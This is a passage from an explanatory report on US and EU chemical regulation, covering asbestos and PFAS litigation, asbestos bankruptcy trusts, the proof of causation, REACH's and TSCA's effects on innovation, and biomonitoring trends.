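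The standard of evidence can also count against a rule that regulates too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE, a persistent flame retardant, because the agency had not adequately justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. EPA needs a lot of data to defend both what it restricts and what it leaves alone, and that data is still slow to obtain under TSCA.

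Republican committee drafts early in 2026 would have renewed EPA's power to charge fees and significantly amended TSCA, but Democrats received them coolly. A separate bill, the Sound Science Act of 2026, would add to EPA's duties during an evaluation and widen judicial review. Congress put the amendments off as the midterm elections approached. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to Aidala, which makes the Republican drafts unlikely to pass in their present form.

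EPA's power to charge these fees expires on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap law described in Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Delay has already cost EPA some of this income. For each of the five chemicals selected in December 2024, the manufacturers together owe about $4.3 million, and the first half is due 180 days after EPA publishes the final scope of its evaluation. The final scopes were due in mid-2025, but by June 2026 EPA had published only one draft, for vinyl chloride, and could not yet bill any of the manufacturers.

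## What did lawsuits over toxic products achieve?

EPA restricted so few existing chemicals under TSCA that Americans harmed by the others had to rely mostly on state injury law. Two large groups of lawsuits tested that law, one over asbestos and the other over PFAS, the persistent chemicals used in non-stick pans. In both, companies paid billions of dollars, decades after the first exposures.

### Asbestos

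Asbestos resists fire and insulates well, and American builders, shipyards and factories used more of it each decade until consumption peaked in 1973. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) gives estimates that 27 million to 100 million Americans had been exposed by then. Doctors knew by 1900 that asbestos scarred workers' lungs, and by 1960 researchers had linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. These diseases typically take decades to appear, so a company could sell asbestos for a generation before many of its victims fell ill.

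Federal courts began hearing asbestos injury claims in the 1960s. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to uphold a product-liability judgment against an asbestos manufacturer. The same court later overturned EPA's asbestos ban. In the early successful cases, plaintiffs' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had concealed the dangers or could have foreseen them. Federal workplace rules on asbestos date from the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall in use came from lawsuits.

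In *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a study by the research institute RAND, Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) counted about 730,000 claimants up to the end of 2002. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on their claims. Of each dollar, 42 cents went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to plaintiffs' lawyers and related expenses. The claimants' share had risen only slightly from the 37 cents reported in a 1983 RAND study, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*.

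The people receiving the money also changed. By the early 2000s, 90% of new claimants had conditions other than cancer, and some evidence suggested that most of them could still carry on daily activities. Many might become seriously ill later, but each payment left less for people already dying. Most cases settled for a flat amount that lawyers negotiated, and courts sometimes tried as many as 100 cases together. Carroll and colleagues call individual justice in asbestos litigation a myth.

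As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, plaintiffs sued companies with weaker connections to asbestos. At least 8,400 businesses and other organisations, from nearly every American industry, had been sued by 2002. Carroll and colleagues point out that this undermines deterrence, because a company that expects to be sued whatever it does has no reason to change its behaviour. Milliman, a consultancy, estimates that plaintiffs still file more than 3,500 asbestos cases a year and may name dozens or even hundreds of defendants in each. Its *AI-powered asbestos defense could unlock $1 billion or more in annual savings* (2026) reports that defendants often spend at least as much on their defence as on compensation. Milliman sells its services to defendants, and its estimate is well above RAND's, which put defence costs up to 2002 at less than half of the amount paid to claimants and their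 lawyers.

### When the money ran out

By 2011 about 100 companies had declared bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos. Since 1994 American bankruptcy law has let such a company transfer its asbestos liabilities, along with some of its assets, to a trust. The company can then stay in business, and present and future victims must claim from the trust. The trust assigns each disease a value and pays a percentage of it. The trustees set the percentage so that some money will remain for people who have not yet fallen ill. In a GAO example, a trust that values a claim at $100,000 and pays 44% sends the claimant $44,000.

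Most trusts pay less than that. In *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), a RAND study partly funded by asbestos defendants and insurers, Lloyd Dixon and colleagues surveyed the 26 largest active trusts. These trusts paid between 1.1% and 100% of a claim's value, with a median of 25%. The median value they assigned to a mesothelioma claim was $126,000 before this reduction and $27,000 after it. Victims can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent, but trusts do not publish payments to individuals, so the total a typical victim receives is unknown.

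The oldest trust pays for harm done by Johns-Manville, once a leading asbestos manufacturer. Lederer (2005) testified to the Senate that the trust was funded with about $2.2 billion in 1988 and had received more than 690,000 claims by September 2005. That initial funding comes to about $3,200 a claim before expenses. The trust paid 10% of each claim's value until 2000 and then cut the share to 5%. It was still paying 5.1% in 2025, according to the consumer site Drugwatch. In 2024 it settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million, or about $3,600 each, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims.

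Trustees keep adjusting these percentages. Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) announced a cut from 8% to 7%, while APG Asbestos Trust (2023) raised its rate from 4.5% to 5.3%. Cuts have been more common. *Dubious Distribution*, Scarcella and Kelso's report for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 later paid an average of 60% of what they had paid that year.

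This is the judgment-proof problem on a national scale. Johns-Manville was large and profitable while it was exposing workers to asbestos, but every year of sales added future claims, and nothing required it to set money aside for them. When a company goes bankrupt, its current shareholders bear the loss, even though they may not have owned the shares when the harm was done.

Asbestos bankruptcies continue. In August 2026 Mealey's (2026) reported that Uniroyal Holding had filed for bankruptcy, citing more than 35,000 pending asbestos cases. Some corporate groups put only their asbestos liabilities into bankruptcy. In 2019 CertainTeed, a building-products company owned by the French group Saint-Gobain, moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company, DBMP, which filed for bankruptcy a few months later. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let two claimants sue while the bankruptcy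 case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saint-Gobain Unit Defeats Asbestos Claimants’ Effort to Litigate* (2026).

Trusts have one clear advantage over courts, which is lower cost. In 2008, about 95% of the largest trusts' spending went to claimants, before the claimants paid their own lawyers. If those lawyers took 25%, as RAND was told they typically do, claimants kept about 71 cents of each dollar, compared with 42 cents in court. The 71 cents doesn't account for the cost of negotiating the bankruptcies. A trust also begins operating only after earlier lawsuits have established that the product was dangerous and that the company should pay.

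### Proving the cause

A plaintiff who blames a chemical for a disease has to prove general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause the disease in people, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's disease. The usual standard of proof for both in American civil courts is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%.

Specific causation is fairly easy to prove for mesothelioma, because asbestos causes most cases. Lung cancer has many causes, and a tumour does not usually show which one was responsible. Courts then often turn to the relative risk, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If the relative risk is *R*, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the chemical is roughly

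*(R − 1)/R*.

This share exceeds one half only if *R* is above 2. Some American courts have therefore looked for studies showing that exposure more than doubles the risk.

Suppose a solvent reaches a group of people, 100 of whom would have developed a certain cancer anyway. The table shows what happens if every patient sues and the court relies only on the relative risk. The last two columns give the firm's total payments, measured in full awards.

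| Relative risk | Cases | Cases the solvent caused | Chance that it caused any one case | Firm pays under the 50% rule | Firm pays in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 300 | 200 |

In the first row, the solvent has given 50 people cancer, and the firm owes nothing, however good the science is. In the third, it pays for 100 cancers that it did not cause. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, calls the first problem "recurring misses". A firm whose share of the blame is always below one half never has to pay, so it has no reason to take care.

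The formula is only a guide, because it averages over people with very different exposures and can understate the chemical's role if exposure brings forward a cancer that would have developed later anyway. A plaintiff with a heavy dose and no other risk factors may have a much stronger case than the average suggests, but must first prove the dose. In April 2026 the Texas Supreme Court declined to decide when asbestos plaintiffs must prove their dose, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Burford v. Howmet Aerospace Inc*. The Chamber had urged the court to insist on strict proof.

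Proportional liability, the rule in the last column, makes the firm pay each victim a fraction of the loss equal to the chance that it was responsible. Its total payments then match the harm it did. The best-known version is market-share liability, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women who had become ill because their mothers took the prescription drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. There was little doubt that the drug itself had caused the illnesses. Most courts have refused to extend market-share liability to asbestos, partly because asbestos products vary so much in how dangerous they are.

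David Kaye showed that the 50% rule minimises errors in the cases that reach court. If a victim has lost $100 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant was responsible, dismissing the claim produces an expected error of $40. Awarding $40 produces an expected error of $48, because the defendant pays $60 too little if responsible and $40 too much if not. Shavell replies that liability is meant to prevent harm, so a firm's total payments matter more than accuracy in each case. A firm that paid $40 in every such case would face the right incentive.

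Proportional liability would also bring more claims into court, against more defendants, and each would require an estimate of the exact probability that the defendant caused the harm. It may weaken research too, because a company with a fifth of the market that pays for a safety improvement to everyone's product saves only a fifth of the damages the improvement prevents. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein have suggested making a company liable for uncertainty that it created or was best placed to prevent. Their proposal resembles Wagner's idea of shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers that did no basic testing.

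### PFAS and the C8 Science Panel

From 1951, DuPont used PFOA (also called C8), a PFAS chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew. By 1984 they knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and they had just learned that it was in the water supplies of nearby communities. At a meeting that year they could have stopped using PFOA, kept using it and paid to reduce the pollution, or kept using it without reducing the pollution. They chose the last option, and DuPont doubled production.

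Almost none of the DuPont and 3M documents examined in *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) would be public without lawsuits. The paper compares 39 documents from the companies, the two main American makers of PFAS, with published research. By 1970 the companies had evidence that PFAS were highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. They had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before similar findings became public. The secrecy was not complete, since 3M's medical director published findings of fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980, and outside scientists reported liver damage in animals during the 1980s. The documents come from a lawyer who sued DuPont, so they may not be typical of the companies' files.

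A landowner named Tennant filed the first lawsuit in 1998 over sludge containing PFOA that DuPont had dumped on his property. Documents from the case led EPA to take action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to report information that TSCA required it to disclose. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and $6.2 million for environmental projects. This was a record at the time, but less than 2% of DuPont's annual PFOA revenue of $1 billion.

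Residents near the plant also brought a class action, and a West Virginia court approved the settlement in February 2005. Tavrn, a legal-technology company, values the settlement at $107.6 million. DuPont agreed to pay for water filters and a study of the residents' health, in which 69,030 people took part in 2005 and 2006. Lawyers for the residents and DuPont jointly chose the three epidemiologists of the C8 Science Panel. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether a "probable link" with PFOA existed among the residents, meaning a link was more likely than not.

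If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could not deny in residents' trials that PFOA can cause it (general causation). Each plaintiff still had to prove that PFOA had caused their own illness (specific causation). If the panel found no probable link, residents gave up their claims for that disease. Both sides agreed to this before they knew the results, so neither could look for a more favorable expert afterwards.

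In 2011 and 2012, the panel reported probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link with 19 other cancers or adult-onset diabetes, according to AP's *Study: Probable Link Between Teflon Chemical And Cancer*. It also found none with lupus, rheumatoid arthritis or three other autoimmune diseases, according to the C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012). *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by a plaintiffs' law firm, describes links with these other diseases as definitively excluded, but the panel concluded only that the evidence did not make them probable.

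No other American lawsuit has produced better data on an industrial chemical, and few regulators have ordered a study of similar size. But the panel finished 28 years after the 1984 meeting and 61 years after DuPont started using PFOA, and it studied only one of the thousands of PFAS, at one site. The study depended on a persistent lawyer, a traceable source and a wealthy defendant, and Shapira and Zingales conclude that DuPont paid only because of a series of unlikely events.

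In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled more than 3,500 personal injury claims for $670.7 million, an average of about $190,000 each before legal fees. Much larger settlements followed over drinking water. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American public water systems between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion through 2036, and Chemours, DuPont and Corteva agreed to pay $1.185 billion. This money is for testing and filtering water, and none of it compensates people for illness. Water systems had an easier case to prove than patients because a utility can measure PFAS in its wells and add up the cost of removing it, without showing that anyone became ill.

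### Do lawsuits make firms more careful?

DuPont's managers knew of the legal danger, and company insiders called PFOA their "number one legal issue". Shapira and Zingales calculate that continuing to pollute may still have been the most profitable choice. DuPont did not begin to pay large sums until 33 years after the 1984 meeting. At a discount rate of about 7% a year, $1 billion in 2017 was worth about $100 million in 1984. Even managers who foresaw a billion-dollar penalty would have gained by polluting if they put the chance of paying it below 19%. They also had little to fear personally. By the time the news came out, those involved had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

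DuPont is one case, and nobody knows what odds its managers had in mind. But the company was rich, respected and concerned about its reputation, so it should have been easier to deter than most. Delay is also common in toxic litigation. Alston & Bird's *Toxic (Re)Tort* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the defendants in a case over pollution in La Oroya, Peru, which began in 2007, agreed to pay $150 million to more than 1,380 residents.

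Shapira and Zingales would change the interest that courts add to damages, so that firms gain less from delay. They would also let company insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. They are wary of simply raising penalties, because larger penalties give companies more reason to hide the evidence.

Some statistical studies comparing many firms find that liability deters pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) examines a 1998 Supreme Court decision that strengthened parent companies' protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019) examines a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage. About 6% of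 producers left the market, many of them small firms with poor environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply. Both results fit the theory that liability works better when firms expect to pay.

Other studies detected no effect, as in the one on vaccine makers' liability, or found the opposite. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that state laws limiting liability between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs made safety equipment, medicines and medical care cheaper. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. A 1992 review by Don Dewees and Michael Trebilcock found that injury law deterred companies least where the harm was environmental.

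Defenders of liability reply that court records leave out its successes, such as when a company drops a dangerous chemical for fear of being sued. Every case study of a lawsuit, by contrast, starts with a harm that liability failed to prevent. This is a good reason not to judge the whole system by asbestos and PFOA. Studies such as Akey and Appel's partly answer the objection by measuring how firms respond to the threat of liability, whether or not anyone sues. But these studies cover pollution whose source is known, so they cannot show how much the threat achieves when a disease takes thirty years to appear and has several possible causes.

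Even when a company withdraws a chemical, it is hard to isolate the effect of lawsuits. 3M announced in December 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. It cited tightening regulation and the changing expectations of its customers and investors, but it also faced thousands of lawsuits. The threat of damages probably contributed to the decision, which came more than seventy years after PFAS went into commercial production.

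## What did each chemical law do to innovation?

A company that has to test a new chemical before selling it must earn the cost back from sales. The cost depends mainly on which tests are required, so it is highest per kilogram for products sold in small amounts. *Chemicals Regulation and the Porter Hypothesis* (Frohwein and Hansjürgens, 2005) compares estimates made while the EU was debating REACH. One estimate put the cost of a registration at €31,400 for output of 1–10 tonnes a year and €683,000 for output above 1,000 tonnes. Spread over ten years of sales, that is about €1.57 a kilogram for a company making 2 tonnes a year and less than one cent a kilogram for one making 10,000 tonnes.

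Testing also takes time, from about three months in the lowest band to as much as five years in the highest. Bulk producers compete on price and seldom launch new substances, so delays do them little harm. Makers of speciality chemicals, many of them small, compete by meeting customers' requests quickly. A rule that treats every firm alike may therefore favour large firms, and if it covers only new products, it also favours existing products. But tests and restrictions can also help innovators, because buyers who learn that a solvent is dangerous look for a replacement. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

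### Europe and America before REACH

Differences between European and US rules on new chemicals once created something close to a natural experiment. From 1981, a company needed test data on a new substance before selling more than 10 kg of it a year in Europe. Above one tonne, it needed a "base set" of tests, including a 28-day study in rats, at an average cost of about €85,000. In the United States, it had to send EPA only a notice and whatever data it already had.

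*European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (Nordbeck and Faust, 2002) reviews a study published in 2000 by Manfred Fleischer and colleagues, which compared Europe, Japan and the United States on four measures. American companies seemed to get more profit and more patents from their research spending, but the data could not show that chemical law was the reason. The number of innovations that companies described in their annual reports did not differ significantly between the three regions. Only the count of new substances showed a large gap, averaging 425 a year in the United States, 154 in Japan and 143 in the EU. Fleischer treated this count as the decisive measure in *Regulierungswettbewerb und Innovation in der chemischen Industrie* (2001), a paper on whether countries compete through their chemical laws. The 2000 study recommended that the EU adopt the American system.

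The Japanese figure fits that conclusion poorly. Japan required far fewer tests, mainly to check whether a substance would persist in the environment, yet it had about as few new substances as Europe.

The American and European counts are also hard to compare directly. Fleischer and colleagues cut the American figure by a quarter because the two systems treated polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, differently. The European count leaves out chemicals that sold less than 10 kg a year. Many American companies also send a notice for a chemical and never make it. By GAO's figures, EPA reviewed about 1,600 new chemicals a year up to 2007, and companies made only about 700 of them. The American average in the comparison was about 570 before the polymer correction, so it seems to exclude most of the abandoned notices.

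Averages over the whole period hide a larger problem, which Nordbeck and Faust found by looking at the counts year by year.

| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Substances exempt as already on sale | About 62,000 | About 100,000 |
| New substances a year at the start | Rose quickly | About a dozen |
| Highest level | About 1,000 in 1988 | Over 300 from 1996 |
| Position in 1999 | Down to about the European level | Still over 300 |

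The American figures in the table include polymers, so a like-for-like count for 1999 might put the United States behind Europe. Europe's count of new substances kept rising after it tightened its test requirements in 1992, which is hard to explain if the cost of tests was the main obstacle. But the same reform made a notification in one country valid throughout the Community, which raised the value of each new product and may have hidden the effect of the extra tests.

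The early gap may have had other causes. European companies had a much longer list of exempt substances, so they had less need of new ones. EPA's methods for predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure were not much use until the late 1980s, so American companies may have faced little scrutiny during the boom. Both governments kept the identities of many new substances secret, so researchers could not check whether the extra American ones were important products or minor variants. Nordbeck and Faust, who supported the reform that became REACH, concluded that nobody had proved that European testing rules discouraged innovation, but their evidence does not rule it out.

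### The advantage of being old

Both systems exempted chemicals already on sale from the rules for new ones. A Senate committee argued in 1976 for checking new chemicals first, because preventing a danger is cheapest before anyone makes the product, when no jobs or factories depend on it (Applegate 2008, *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*). But the exemption meant that each new chemical had to compete with old ones whose makers had never paid for tests.

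Suppose a company could earn €200,000 from an old solvent or €260,000 from a new one, and the tests cost €85,000. If only the new solvent needs tests, it earns €175,000 after testing, so the company keeps selling the old one. If both need tests, the new solvent earns €175,000 and the old one €115,000, so the company switches. Exempting old chemicals from testing can therefore keep an old product on the market even when customers would pay more for a new one, whichever is safer.

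Companies did respond in this way. In 1993, Erich Staudt and colleagues interviewed experts and studied cases in the German chemical industry. They found that companies had shifted research from new substances to new uses for exempt ones, and had sometimes moved projects abroad, but stressed that regulation was only one of several causes. The exempt substances made up more than 99% of the volume on the European market. From 1993 the EU tried to assess the worst of them, but by the end of 2001 it had finished assessing only 11 of the 140 on its priority lists. Companies could keep selling these substances in the meantime, so they gained from delay.

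Applegate describes REACH as deliberately reversing many of the choices Congress made in TSCA. REACH replaced the EU's separate procedures for old and new substances with one set of tonnage bands, and it made the rules lighter for most new substances. Companies now have to register a substance only from one tonne a year, up from 10 kg, and the 28-day animal study starts at 10 tonnes instead of one. About 90% of the new substances under the earlier EU system were sold in volumes below 10 tonnes a year.

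Old products kept some advantages, including later deadlines and lighter data requirements in the lowest band. Their makers can also share the cost of tests, while a newcomer with a unique molecule must pay for them alone. If three companies sell the old solvent in the example, each pays about €28,000 and earns about €172,000, so the new solvent still earns slightly more. If ten companies sell it, each earns €191,500, and the old solvent is again more profitable.

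### Patents and trade after 2007

REACH applies to every chemical company in Europe, so researchers can't compare affected European firms with unaffected ones. *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation* (Ghisetti and Quatraro, 2015) instead compares the same firms' patent applications before and after the law, in 2004–2007 and 2008–2011. The sample was 289 firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered substances for use in food production. They applied for fewer patents in the second period. But European chemical patents had been falling since 2000, and once the researchers removed that trend the difference disappeared, both for patents in general and for environmental technology.

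This is only weak evidence that REACH had no effect, because the data end a year after the first registration deadline and firms that expected the law may have changed their research before 2007. Ghisetti and Quatraro suspected that the long deadlines encouraged firms to wait.

*Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation* (Biggi, 2023) covers 3,120 inventions whose patents claimed at least one of 44 substances added to REACH's Candidate List of substances of very high concern between 2008 and 2011. Patents filed after the listing claimed 39.8% more compounds than similar patents filed before it, and 23% more compounds that no earlier European patent had claimed.

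Those percentages need heavy discounting. Some of the earlier patents date back to 1978, so part of the difference may reflect changes in the habits of chemists and patent lawyers over three decades. Companies often claim hundreds of compounds to keep rivals away from a promising area, so a longer list need not mean more invention. The results table also gives standard errors of 15.8 and 1.5 for estimated effects of 0.398 and 0.230. If those standard errors are correct, neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the table marks both as highly significant.

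*Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) used a better design. Because the EU listed substances at different times, Biggi could compare patents on listed substances with patents on those not yet listed. Using European patents from 1990 to 2016, the study found that listing a substance led to substantially more novel patents and significantly less toxic ones. This is the best evidence that REACH changed the direction of research, but it concerns inventions, and companies never sell many of the things they patent.

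*Trade and Strategic Adjustments to EU Environmental Policy in Italian Industry*, a master's thesis by Mollo (2025), used data on sales and research spending and found a less encouraging response among Italian manufacturers after the EU put PFOA on the Candidate List in 2013 and later banned it. Mollo compared firms that had traded in types of goods that can contain PFOA with firms that had not. The exposed firms shifted their imports and exports toward other EU countries, where suppliers and customers faced the same rules. They cut spending on research and development, while their intangible assets, such as patents and licences, grew after 2020. Mollo interprets this to mean that they abandoned research on PFOA and paid for certification and new processes instead of new products.

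She found no sign of the move abroad that critics of strict environmental law often predict for firms' production. But her measure of exposure is indirect, since a firm may trade in plastic tubes without using PFOA. The later years of her data also include the pandemic.

### Did small firms suffer more?

Economists expected the fixed costs of REACH to hurt small firms, but the forecasts varied by tonnage. Frohwein and Hansjürgens report that large companies were likely to drop 12% of the chemicals they sold in the 1–10 tonne band, while small and medium-sized firms were likely to drop only 6%. Small firms earn high margins on these products, whereas large companies may consider them a nuisance. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes the pattern reversed, and large companies were likely to withdraw 3% of their chemicals and smaller ones 16%.

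A small firm may therefore suffer most when a large supplier drops an ingredient it needs. In a 2012 evaluation for the European Commission, cited by Ghisetti and Quatraro, 35% of the firms surveyed said that at least one supplier had withdrawn a substance, though most could find a replacement. The figure doesn't show how important the lost substances were, and suppliers drop products for other reasons too. The evaluation also found that some firms had cut production to stay below a tonnage threshold, so the rule discouraged them from growing.

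Mollo's results go against the expected pattern. Small exposed firms had temporary gains in turnover and value added up to 2020, while large ones had significant losses after 2021, when the ban took full effect. She suggests that small firms adapted sooner and that large ones put off changes until they had to make them. None of these studies counts firms that closed because of REACH, so the most serious claim about small companies remains untested.

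### New chemicals in America since 2016

TSCA's stated policy has always been that regulation should not "impede unduly" technological innovation (Bergeson and Engler, 2019, *Chemical Innovation and New TSCA*). For forty years EPA could follow this policy by letting companies proceed without a decision, but since 2016 they have had to wait for one, often for more than a year.

A wait like that can cost a company more than preparing a European dossier. Suppose a new chemical would earn €200,000 a year until its patent expires. If the review takes an extra year, the company loses €200,000, over six times the €31,400 estimate for registering a low-volume substance under REACH. European companies also know in advance which tests they need, and they may start selling three weeks after filing if ECHA raises no objection. American companies pay less at first but cannot predict how long the review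 will take.

Old products benefit from this too, because nearly all of them stay on sale unevaluated while new competitors wait for review. *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?*, a 2019 briefing from Indiana University, cites a survey in which American chemical makers consistently earned 10% to 20% of their revenue from new products, so long delays could matter. The backlog is evidence of how long companies wait, but not of how many products they abandon.

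### Restrictions as a market for substitutes

When a product is restricted, its customers look for a replacement. The economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that more than cover the cost of complying. Frohwein and Hansjürgens doubted that REACH would do this for speciality chemical makers, who need a wide choice of ingredients and have to get products to market quickly.

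Ashford and Heaton (1983), in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, describe a 1979 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of how companies responded to rules on lead, mercury, PCBs and vinyl chloride. How strict a rule was, including its cost and timetable, affected the response more than whether it specified a method or a result. Chemical and petroleum companies developed substitutes for PCBs, and makers of vinyl chloride plastics found new ways to carry out the basic reaction. Old industries with settled methods often responded as inventively as young ones. Many firms also found that changes they made to comply improved their main products.

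Companies usually adapted technology that was nearly ready, and radical inventions were rare, possibly because the rules were largely based on what was already feasible. The four substances were notorious, so the study offers little evidence about rules on chemicals whose dangers are less clear.

Critics replied that regulation diverts researchers from new products. One group of industry authors guessed in 1982 that health, safety and environmental concerns motivated 10% to 20% of chemical research. Another study cited a fall in research spending as a share of sales between 1970 and 1976, but Ashford and Heaton note that the share had been falling since 1960, before most of the regulation. They also acknowledge that most studies asserted harm to small firms without good data.

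*Report finds stronger regulation spurs chemical innovation* (Burke, 2013) describes a more recent report by an advocacy group, the Center for International Environmental Law, which found that patents for alternative chemicals increased each time governments introduced new rules. This supports the idea that restrictions redirect research, but it cannot show that total innovation rose, because the same chemists might otherwise have invented something else.

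Innovation also depends on whether a rule will last. Ashford and Heaton argue that outsiders develop substitutes only if they are fairly sure of a market, and give a ban on some uses of asbestos as an example. When a court overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, any company that had invested in replacements lost its protected market. Makers of alternatives to methylene chloride have faced the same problem since September 2026.

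A requirement to publish data gives companies a weaker push to innovate. Ashford (2005), written with L. Koch, discusses the objection that information alone does not force companies to develop new technology. Biggi's findings suggest that listing a chemical can do more, perhaps because companies treat the listing as a warning that a ban may follow.

### More products or better ones?

A count of new chemicals gives a safer solvent the same weight as a slightly different dye. Nordbeck and Faust report that about 70% of the new substances in the European system met the criteria for a danger label, most often as irritants or environmental hazards. A law that reduced the number of new substances might have done some good if the ones that never appeared were worse than those they would have replaced.

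After a 1962 law required American drug makers to prove that their products worked, the number of new drugs fell. Ashford and Heaton report preliminary findings from MIT that a larger share of the new drugs offered a real advantage over existing treatments, and that more of them had milder side effects. Easy discoveries may also have been running out, so the law may not explain the whole change.

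Test data can help buyers choose among chemicals in the same way. In the 1990s a German government agency used the dossiers on new substances to publish lists of products that had shown no dangerous properties. When REACH lowered the requirements for small volumes, it made such products cheaper to launch but gave their makers less evidence to prove that the products were safer.

The research does not reliably estimate how many useful chemicals either law prevented, but it gives fairly good reason to think that exempting old products held back new ones and that credible restrictions moved some research toward alternatives. A government that wants both safety data and innovation would therefore do better to test old and new products alike than to test neither.

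## Did either chemical law reduce harm?

REACH and TSCA exist to prevent illness and environmental damage, but researchers find this effect the hardest to measure. A cancer may appear thirty years after the exposure that caused it, and the first REACH registration deadline passed only in 2010. People also absorb many chemicals at once, along with tobacco smoke and polluted air, so researchers can seldom trace a change in the rate of a disease to one substance.

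Researchers also lack an unaffected group for comparison. Tranfo, Caporossi and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Trends of Urinary Phthalate Concentrations in Two Populations*, tested the urine of 157 Italian volunteers in 2011 and 171 others in 2016, before and after the EU began to require authorisation for some phthalates, which make plastics flexible. Changes in diet, packaging and imports over those five years could also affect the results, and because REACH covers the whole EU, a study like this has no similar Europeans outside the law to compare the volunteers with. Americans are a poor comparison group because many manufacturers sell in both markets and may sell a product changed for Europe everywhere.

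A chemical law improves health in steps. Companies produce data, an authority restricts a substance, companies use less of it, people absorb less, and fewer fall ill. REACH has done more than TSCA on the first two steps, but the evidence on the later ones is thinner.

### Did companies use less?

Use has fallen most clearly for substances that need authorisation under REACH. ECHA found a 97% drop in the volume used under the first 24 authorisations it reviewed, according to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter. That figure covers a small set of users and does not show what they used instead. Authorisation also lets some known harm continue. ECHA put the economic value of permitted uses without viable alternatives at €8.7 billion a year and their health costs at €0.5 billion.

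There is less to measure under TSCA, because each of the five rules EPA has issued on existing chemicals since 2016 has been struck down, challenged in court or marked for amendment.

### What blood and urine samples show

Human biomonitoring, which measures chemicals in people's blood, urine or tissue, tests whether exposure has fallen. One of the largest falls is in PFOS, a PFAS once common in stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. EPA's *Biomonitoring* (2025) reports that the median level in the blood of American women aged 16 to 49 fell from 24 nanograms per millilitre in 1999–2000 to 2.3 in 2017–2020, halving about every five and a half years. *Presence of Legacy and Emerging PFAS in Human Liver Specimens* (Agudelo Areiza, Becanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the body takes 1.3 to 8.5 years to clear half of its PFOS or PFOA. The fall is therefore consistent with a sharp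 drop in new exposure around 2000.

No TSCA ban caused that drop. 3M, the only American maker of PFOS, announced in 2000 that it would stop production by the end of 2002, according to the medical review *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Exposure and Ischemic Heart Disease*. The phase-out was voluntary, but 3M worked with EPA on it, according to *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances in water and wastewater*. A company may volunteer for a phase-out because it expects a rule requiring one.

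Lawsuits probably did more to reduce PFOA. Documents from the first case against DuPont led EPA to act against the company in 2004. In 2006, eight manufacturers joined an EPA programme to cut PFOA emissions and product content by 95% by 2010 and to eliminate them by 2015. Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2020, blood levels of PFOA in Americans aged 12 and over fell by more than 74%, and levels of PFOS by more than 87%.

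German data make it unlikely that REACH caused the fall in Europe. PFOS in young adults in Münster has fallen by more than 90% since 1986, according to the presentation *Umweltprobenbank und PFAS* (2021). *Pre-regulatory actions as a driver for reduced PFAS emissions* (Badry, Lämmer and colleagues, 2025) analysed stored human blood, deer livers, fish and gull eggs, and found that PFOS peaked in the late 1990s, even before 3M's announcement. Across the PFAS studied, regulation generally arrived 10 to 15 years after the turning point. The paper concludes that companies changed products because they expected the rules. The timing fits that explanation, but companies could also have been responding to customers or to the fear of lawsuits.

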